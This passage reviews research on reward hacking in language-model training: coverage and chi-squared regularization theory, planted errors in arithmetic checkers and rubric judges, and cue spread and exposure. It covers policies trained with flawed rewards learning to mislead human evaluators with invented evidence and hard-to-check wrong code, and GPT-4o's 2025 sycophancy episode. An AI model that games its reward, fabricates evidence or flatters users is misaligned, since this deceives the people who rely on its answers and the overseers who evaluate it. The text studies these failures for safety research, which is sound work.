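where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain and risks doing harm. Data also has steeply diminishing returns: by this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy's peak was the best result from best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks when the preference labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show that the law holds during reinforcement learning.

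Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on the choices of language-model judges that compared pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard and gave the policies Elo ratings, which summarize many pairwise contests in one number.

Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold judge more often on stories by people, but they usually trained worse policies. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of the test pairs, but its policy peaked at 803 Elo and fell to 501 by step 460. The untrained version of the same judge agreed on only 60.0%, yet its policy was at 542 Elo at step 460. With a trained judge that answered directly, the policy peaked at 961 Elo.

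The reasoning judges and the direct-answer judges were also trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge also answered directly, which may have favoured judges like it, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. But the fall from 803 to 501 doesn't depend on that comparison. The judge was highly accurate on human stories but became unreliable on the stories its own policy learned to write.

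### Coverage

Theorists describe this problem as one of *coverage*, meaning how well the preference data represent the answers that a policy produces. π₀ now denotes the policy that produced the answers in the data. The coverage coefficient of another policy π is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the answers that π produces. It is 1 when the two policies are the same. If π always gives one answer that π₀ gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100.

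Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on π₀'s answers is 0.01. The model could still be off by 0.1 on an answer that π₀ gives 1% of the time, or by 1 on an answer it gives 0.01% of the time. In general, the possible error grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient.

Better algorithms can't remove this limit entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that every method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model falls short of a target policy, in at least one case, by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), where C is the target's coverage coefficient and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on π₀'s answers. The paper also derives a two-part bound on the shortfall of best-of-n sampling. One part shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the other grows with the square root of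 n, because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues covers the extreme case, in which the data contain almost no information about a prompt. It bounds the expected gain, in standard deviations of true reward, by √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. If pM is 0.01, no policy has an expected gain above 0.2 standard deviations, though the policy can still move a long way on such a prompt.

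### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for poorly covered answers and propose adding a penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*:

D = ½ · E₀[(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1)²]

The coverage coefficient equals 1 + 2D, so this penalty limits poor coverage directly. The reason it also limits the damage from errors follows from an exact version of the covariance rule. For any policy and any property f,

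E_π[f] − E₀[f] = Cov₀(f, π/π₀)

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the change in f's average is at most f's standard deviation under π₀ times √(2D). If f is the reward model's error, a small D keeps its average from growing much. In the power-law example, a gain of 15 requires almost no KL divergence but a D of at least 150.

The optimal policy changes too. With a KL penalty, a lead of 1 point and a β of 0.1 can multiply an answer's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a chi-squared penalty, the limit is 1 + 1/β, or 11. As long as no probability falls to zero, the new optimum is

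π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · (1 + (r(x,y) − r̄)/β)

where r̄ is the average score under π₀. This is linear in the score, which makes the covariance rule exact. In the four-answer length example, a chi-squared penalty with β at 2 gives an average length of 312.5 words, and exactly half the answers are right in both cases. A KL-penalized policy with the same average length would be right either 56% or 44% of the time.

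Huang, Zhan and colleagues also describe a case in which the reward model has to guess. In the version with 1,000 comparisons, a safe answer worth 0.5 makes up half of π₀'s output. Two rare answers, each with probability 1 in 2,000, are worth 1 and 0, and everything else is worth 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model has to pick one as the excellent answer when the data don't show which it is. Suppose it picks the wrong one.

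| Policy | Writes the safe answer | Writes the overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty does nearly as well here once β is large enough, but the developer cannot know in advance how large that is. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that even with the best β, a policy trained with a KL penalty approaches the safe answer's reward far more slowly as the data grow.

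Their argument concerns the worst case. If the reward model were as likely to guess right as wrong, the policy with the KL penalty at 0.05 would earn 0.98 half the time and 0.02 the other half, for the same average of 0.50 as the chi-squared policy. In this example, the chi-squared penalty removes this variation without raising the average. It would raise the average if most rare, highly scored answers were bad, which seems likely for language models.

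Huang, Block and colleagues tested a chi-squared version of answer selection on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model without selection.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
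| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Chi-squared selection prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favours chi-squared selection, because the researchers chose its best β but not the best n for the other method.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports similar results for agents in several environments built to study reward hacking. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives that theory's penalty strength as proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker.

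When the correlation is zero, even this penalty can't guarantee an improvement. The proxy reward can rise by at most √(2D) standard deviations, and an error unrelated to quality can rise by as many. The whole gain could therefore be error, and the only policy sure to be no worse than the reference model is the reference model itself.

Neither penalty does much to stop a policy from exploiting a common cue. A policy that goes from using bullet points in 20% of its answers to using them in all of them can do so with a KL divergence of 1.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 2. A policy that always gives one answer whose original probability was one in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000. The chi-squared penalty is therefore far stricter about rare answers, but this does little to help when the reward model overrates bullet points, because the reference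 model already uses them often.

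## Which fixed errors the policy finds, and when they cause a plateau or collapse

A cue can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it and the reward model overrates answers that contain it. Real reward models overrate many such cues at once, and the true reward is usually unknown, so an ordinary training run rarely shows why one error spread and another did not. Two groups of researchers therefore deliberately added errors, one to an arithmetic checker and the other to a language-model judge.

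### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems that a program can check exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. In each of the 500 steps, the policy answered 64 new problems four times each. It was trained on rewards from a checker with a deliberate error, while an exact checker recorded the true reward.

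Some of the planted rules rejected right answers, for example if they contained a formula set on its own line or were in English. Others accepted wrong answers that came close to the right number or contained a chosen word. For comparison, the researchers also flipped verdicts at random. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

- *Ideal*: the checker makes almost no errors, and true reward rises as far as the model can take it.
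- *Delay*: true reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- *Plateau*: true reward rises, then levels off well below the ideal.
- *Collapse*: true reward falls during training, often almost to zero.

The table shows single-try accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
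| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects right answers with a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
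| Accepts any answer with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delay" understates the harm in some of these runs. With half of its right answers rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points short of the ideal after 500 steps. Random errors can do much less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and found that random noise of up to 20% lowered performance by about one point or less, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. They also conclude that a checker's average error rate does not describe what the policy learns from it.

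Wrongly rejected answers did little lasting harm because the policy could change their form. When the checker rejected everything in English, almost no answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector misclassified, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. Changing the form of an answer would not help if a checker rejected every answer to one kind of problem, because all the scores would be tied and the policy would learn nothing from those problems.

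Scores also end up tied in a plateau. When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer. Most groups then contained only accepted answers, so their advantages were all zero and training stalled. The checker had not changed, but its Youden's J had fallen to about zero because the policy had moved to answers on which the checker did no better than chance.

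A policy on a plateau may have kept most of its ability. Given 16 tries per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% after ideal training. The model trained with "python" solved only 4.0%.

### What comes with the word

The rules for "Certainly" and "python" are identical except for the word, but the policies' answers differed in more than the word. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and invented the program's output, which was usually wrong. In the random-reward experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave better answers when it used code, so the same cue can come with good answers in one model and bad ones in another.

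Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the *conditional advantage* of a cue t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A\*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of sampled answers that contain the cue, and A\* is an answer's advantage computed from the true reward. C(t) is positive if answers with the cue are better than average and negative if they are worse. Suppose 20% of all answers are right, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If 30% of the answers with the cue are right, the cue's conditional advantage is about (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4, or +0.25, and if only 10% are right, it is −0.25.

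The covariance between the cue and the normalized true reward is C(t) times the cue's frequency. By the covariance rule, training with an exact checker would therefore at first make the cue more common if C(t) is positive and less common if it is negative.

The researchers then used three-word phrases as cues, with one training run for each. They sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained on all 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and on 22 of the 119 with a negative one. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

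| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. They are a normal part of working through a problem, so they spread along with right answers until the checker accepted almost everything. The other two phrases had nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but only one caused a collapse. "Let me verify" faded and did no harm. "Reason step by", which was about twice as common at the start, spread until the policy repeated its instructions instead of answering.

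Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency, but these four runs don't fit such a simple rule. The product is −0.008 for the harmless phrase and −0.017 for the ruinous one, while "to the result" has the largest product in absolute terms (0.033) and led only to a plateau. The initial frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage seem to matter separately.

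Egashira and colleagues explain that rare, harmful phrases fade because the true reward does not reinforce them. That can't be the whole reason, since the faulty checker gave every answer containing the phrase a reward of 1, so the phrase's advantage was never negative. Competition from right answers without the phrase probably matters too, because they also got a 1 and were more common at the start. Lochab and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient steps favour the more common answers among those with equal rewards. As accuracy rises, answers with the phrase also lose their reward advantage over the average answer. A harmful phrase therefore has to become common before the policy gets good at the task.

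"Rare" here means about 5% of answers, which is still common for a large language model. The experiment doesn't show what happens to cues that initially appear in one in a thousand or one in a million answers.

### Smaller errors that do more harm

A checker with fewer errors can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but true reward ended up lower, especially for OLMo.

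They suggest that the one-sided rule teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right number is 100 and the policy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the best number to aim for is 100, and about 95% of answers pass. If it accepts only 100 to 110, about 48% pass when the policy aims for 100 and about 68% when it aims for 105. The wider rule wastes training signal but doesn't move the best target away from 100.

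The outcome also depends on how reliably the checker rewards a cue. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward first fell as before, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the cue, and training was almost ideal.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% acceptance to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on true reward, so it doesn't change with how often the checker accepts the cue. Comparing average scores explains the result better. If answers with the cue are nearly always wrong, their average score at 50% acceptance is about 0.5. That is higher than the average for ordinary answers at the start, when about 20% are right, but lower once more than half are right. At 80% acceptance, answers with the cue have the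 higher average until 80% of ordinary answers are right.

Youden's J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, helps explain the recovery. Among answers with the cue, the checker accepts every right answer and a share s of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − s. If s is 100%, J is zero, and a policy that always uses the cue gets no further information about correctness from the checker. If s is 80%, J is 0.2, and right answers still score higher on average.

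### Cues the policy did not find

The starting model also matters. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in these answers, so the planted error had no effect on it. But it did worse than the base models with some other errors. When the checker accepted near misses, it collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already get close to the right number, so the faulty reward provided little signal for improvement.

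Length was a fairly weak cue in this setting. The researchers had the checker accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most runs were only delayed, and the share of wrong answers accepted stayed below 30%. Wider ranges were easier to exploit, as were ranges around 300 tokens, roughly the length of the answers that ideal training produces. Unlike a rule that accepts a range of lengths, a preference for longer answers pushes the policy in one direction from any starting point.

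Two errors can also interact. For Qwen, the error of rejecting English answers protected against the "Certainly" error, because the policy switched to Chinese and stopped writing the English word. For OLMo, the same two errors led to complete collapse.

The broad results held up across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one kind of arithmetic problem, with errors far cruder than those of a typical learned preference model.

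### A bonus added to a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted cues in a language-model judge. Their environment, CHERRL, which they also used to test an automatic detector, computes the proxy reward as

biased score = clean score + α · b

The clean score, which stands in for the true reward, comes from a judge that grades the answer against a rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains the chosen cue and to 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. Two of the researchers graded a sample by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

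The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each set they tested four cues: particular wording, a warm tone, praise of the answer itself and a rigid structure. The model exploited the cue in six of the eight settings.

They date its *onset* to the first step at which two measures both pass their thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the cue's frequency among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset. For most cues the choice of thresholds hardly changed the onset, but for the structural cue it ranged from step 301 to step 443.

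They call the ease with which a policy finds an error the error's *discoverability*, and measure it by the onset. To explain the differences, they calculate an *odds ratio* from the answers in the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful answer contains the cue by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, where success means a clean score above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no link between the cue and success. If half of the answers without the cue succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the answers with the cue succeed.

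| Prompts | Cue | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular wording | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular wording | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | rigid structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each set of prompts, the policy found cues sooner when their odds ratios were higher. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such cues along with good answers, while cues linked to failure compete with the clean reward.

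The two settings without exploitation were warm tone on VerInstruct and rigid structure on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues say this is likely because these habits are rare in answers to such prompts. They think the policy might still find them in a longer run, but did not test this.

### How fast a cue spreads, and what it costs

Wang and colleagues use *exploitability* to mean how fast a cue spreads once a policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the cue's frequency rose by at least 40 points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the rigid structure, which was also the hardest cue for the model to produce on request. The model produced it in 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other cues.

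Exploitation began earlier with a larger bonus. For the wording cue on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. The larger bonus didn't make the rigid structure spread faster. That cue took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three bonus sizes, which supports the idea that difficulty was limiting its spread.

The harm also appeared on separate tests. The table shows scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the policies trained on VerInstruct, and on HealthBench for those trained on HealthBench.

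| Reward used in training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for wording | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for rigid structure | 27.3 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for warm tone | no exploitation | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios, and the policy found it last. It still did the most damage, with scores nearly 10 points lower on IFBench and more than 11 points lower on HealthBench than with clean training. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where cues linked to worse answers caused collapse if they spread at all. How early the policy finds an error is therefore not a good guide to how harmful the error will be.

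The policy that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the policy's habits also raise its score from Arena-Hard's grader.

Unlike the arithmetic checker, CHERRL's score still separates good answers from bad ones when they all contain the cue. If every answer in a group gets the bonus, it cancels out of the advantages, and only the clean score counts. The damage should therefore be greatest while some answers have the cue and others don't. Suppose the clean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the answers get a bonus of 0.5 regardless of their quality. The standard deviation of the total rises to about 0.27, so after group normalization a given difference in quality has about 37% of the weight it would have without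 the bonus.

### Frequency, success and acceptance

Egashira et al. and Wang et al. both base their predictions about a cue on its association with true success. Conditional advantage and initial frequency predict how training ends, while the odds ratio is meant to predict when exploitation starts.

The evidence for the odds ratio is weak. Across the six runs, its rank correlation with the onset is −0.83, which just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The ratio also depends on the period over which it is measured. For the rigid structure on VerInstruct, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. For the wording cue on HealthBench, it is 0.91 and 0.78. Over the first 30 steps, the rigid structure therefore has the higher ratio, even though the policy found it 210 steps later than the wording cue. With the bonus at 0.3 or 1.0, the ratios put the two cues in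 the wrong order over both periods. The cues belong to different sets of prompts, so this doesn't refute the pattern within each set, but it weakens the claim that one ratio explains onsets in general.

An odds ratio also doesn't measure how often a cue appears. A cue that appears in one answer in ten thousand can have a ratio of 1, yet the policy will seldom produce it. Wang and colleagues themselves cite rarity to explain the two settings without exploitation.

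Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, build frequency into their prediction and use flaws that real judges already have. The judges compare a policy's maths answer with a reference answer, and some of them accept certain empty or formulaic answers that contain no mathematics. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated the *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

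exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 patterns, and three runs starting from the unaltered model showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and planted examples, and varied the share of each pattern.

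Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in six, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in two. Six further runs used only two patterns each, chosen so that the policy wrote one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In one of these runs, the policy wrote one pattern 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy wrote the other 0.6% of the time and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in this run and in the other five.

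The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as long. The untouched policy's exposure was below 0.03, even assuming a judge accepted every such answer. If this relationship held that far outside the tested range, exploitation would take about 10,000 steps. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would be safe.

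High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect judges from being exploited. Lyu and colleagues measured six judges on the policy's own answers and found balanced accuracies of 93% to 99%. On hard problems, the policy exploited one of these judges in all three runs, but exploited a less accurate judge in only one of three.

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group average, so only a pattern with a higher rate has a positive advantage.

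Comparison with the average also explains a failed prediction. In one run, the researchers blocked the leading pattern and expected the pattern with the next-highest exposure to replace it. The judge accepted answers with this second pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not spread.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

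### A planted cue and an uninformative score

In most of these experiments, the reward model stayed reliable on answers without the cue. In a region at chance, it doesn't, and that changes how strongly a cue attracts the policy. Suppose 5% of answers contain a cue and always get a 1, and the remaining answers get a 0 or a 1. The advantage of the answers with the cue then depends on how the reward model treats the others:

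| Treatment of answers without the cue | Advantage of answers with the cue |
|---|---|
| Accepts only right ones, and 20% are right | 1.78 |
| Accepts only right ones, and 90% are right | 0.32 |
| Accepts half of them at random | 0.95 |
| Accepts none of them | 4.36 |

Where the reward model works, the cue's advantage shrinks as the policy improves, but where the reward model is effectively guessing, the advantage shrinks only as the cue becomes more common.

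In such a region, conditional advantage still describes how the cue's spread would affect answer quality, but it no longer helps predict whether the cue will spread. Right answers without the cue score no better than wrong ones, so they can't displace a harmful cue as they seem to have done with "let me verify". Helpful cues also lose the extra reinforcement they would get from being linked to right answers. Exposure should remain a useful guide, because it depends only on what the policy writes and what the reward model accepts. Planted-cue experiments may therefore understate how easily a rare, harmful cue can spread in a region at chance, though none tests this directly.

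But fixed errors don't have to share a cue. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied natural errors in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests, and the same ones pass every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with either the original tests or a much larger set, using five seeds for each.

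The original tests rewarded many faulty programs, but the policy did not learn to write more of them. Programs that failed the larger test set made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On new problems, the policy trained with the original tests was 0.20 points worse, and a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. In two other model families, the share of faulty programs stayed flat or fell.

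The mistakes were specific to each problem, so learning one would not have helped on the next problem. Zhang examined a pool of faulty programs for the most affected problem, and all 55 genuinely wrong ones were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both passed, they had the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong one. This is the behaviour to expect from tied scores, and it lasted for at least 400 steps in these small models.

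## Style, persuasion and empty answers with real reward models

Unlike the scattered faults in MBPP's tests, many errors by preference models and judges are tied to features that almost any answer can have, such as length or formatting. A policy can find such errors without anyone planting them.

Longer answers are one of the oldest examples of policies exploiting a flawed reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists several early cases of such exploitation. In 2017, a summarizer trained on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, produced barely readable text. In a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the reward model was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and the policy's answers became longer and worse.

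### What grows under a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a language-model judge decided which criteria an answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

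A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but was not used in training. On the starting policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to criteria that counted for more in the rubric.

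| Judge used in training | Questions | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | medical | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | science | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weak medical judge.

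A slowdown in real learning could explain part of the rise from 39% to 65%, because the wrong share can rise even if the policy doesn't find errors any faster. For example, the share would rise by the same amount if the policy first gained 39 wrong credits and 61 right ones, and later 39 wrong and 21 right.

HealthBench scores suggest the weak judge did real harm, though. The policy trained with it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was 0.316 at the last checkpoint and still rising. Each setting had only one training run.

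The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that an answer merely implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. This mix barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The policy apparently wrote more of the kinds of answer that judges already tended to overrate, rather than discovering a single trick.

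A better judge reduced these errors but did not stop the answers from getting worse in other ways. After medical training with the strong judge, the policy gave answers that the panel preferred to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. As training went on, answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

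The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A longer answer has more chances to earn credit for inclusion. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations and do not prove the cause. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward inclusion, so the rising score under the strong judge may overstate how much the answers improved.

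Wording can account for a large part of a reward gain even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. After GRPO training, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. Some of that loss could come from rephrasings that damaged the reasoning, but a score that tracked only the logic should have fallen much less.

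### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether training against a flawed reward also makes a policy better at misleading people. In QuALITY, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. They first trained the policies, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, to imitate example answers, then trained them with PPO.

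For QuALITY, the researchers compared two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments on this task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For APPS, they used an automatic checker that ran only the two easiest unit tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually tried two or three simple tests. The checker's results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

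Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each APPS program. For each task, they evaluated the policy's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The table gives their false-positive rate only for questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in points | False-positive rate, before and after | People's overall error rate, before and after |
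|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific preference model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general preference model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Training with the task-specific reward, which modelled human judgement, led the policy to produce QuALITY answers that people judged less accurately than chance.

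As a control, the researchers trained policies on the true reward. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the proxy rewards therefore seem to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The QuALITY policy had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. On APPS, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. The two-test checker could not measure readability, so it cannot have rewarded confusing code directly. The extra complexity may be a by-product of handling simple inputs as special cases.

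This differs from Zhang's result with MBPP, where weak tests did not lead the policy to write more faulty programs. APPS problems are harder, and the reward used only the two easiest tests, so correct programs probably made up a smaller share of those that earned reward.

The three-minute time limit affects how far the QuALITY result generalizes. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about a quarter of an hour, so people had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. Even before the policy's training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. People used the full three minutes both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors.

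Both policies are small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models. More recent evidence comes from experiments that use language models in place of human evaluators. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study of policies trained against judges that reason before they score. The policies' answers also fooled the stronger judge that served as the gold standard, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. This shows that answers optimized for one evaluator can fool another, but not that they would fool people.

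*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem that reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

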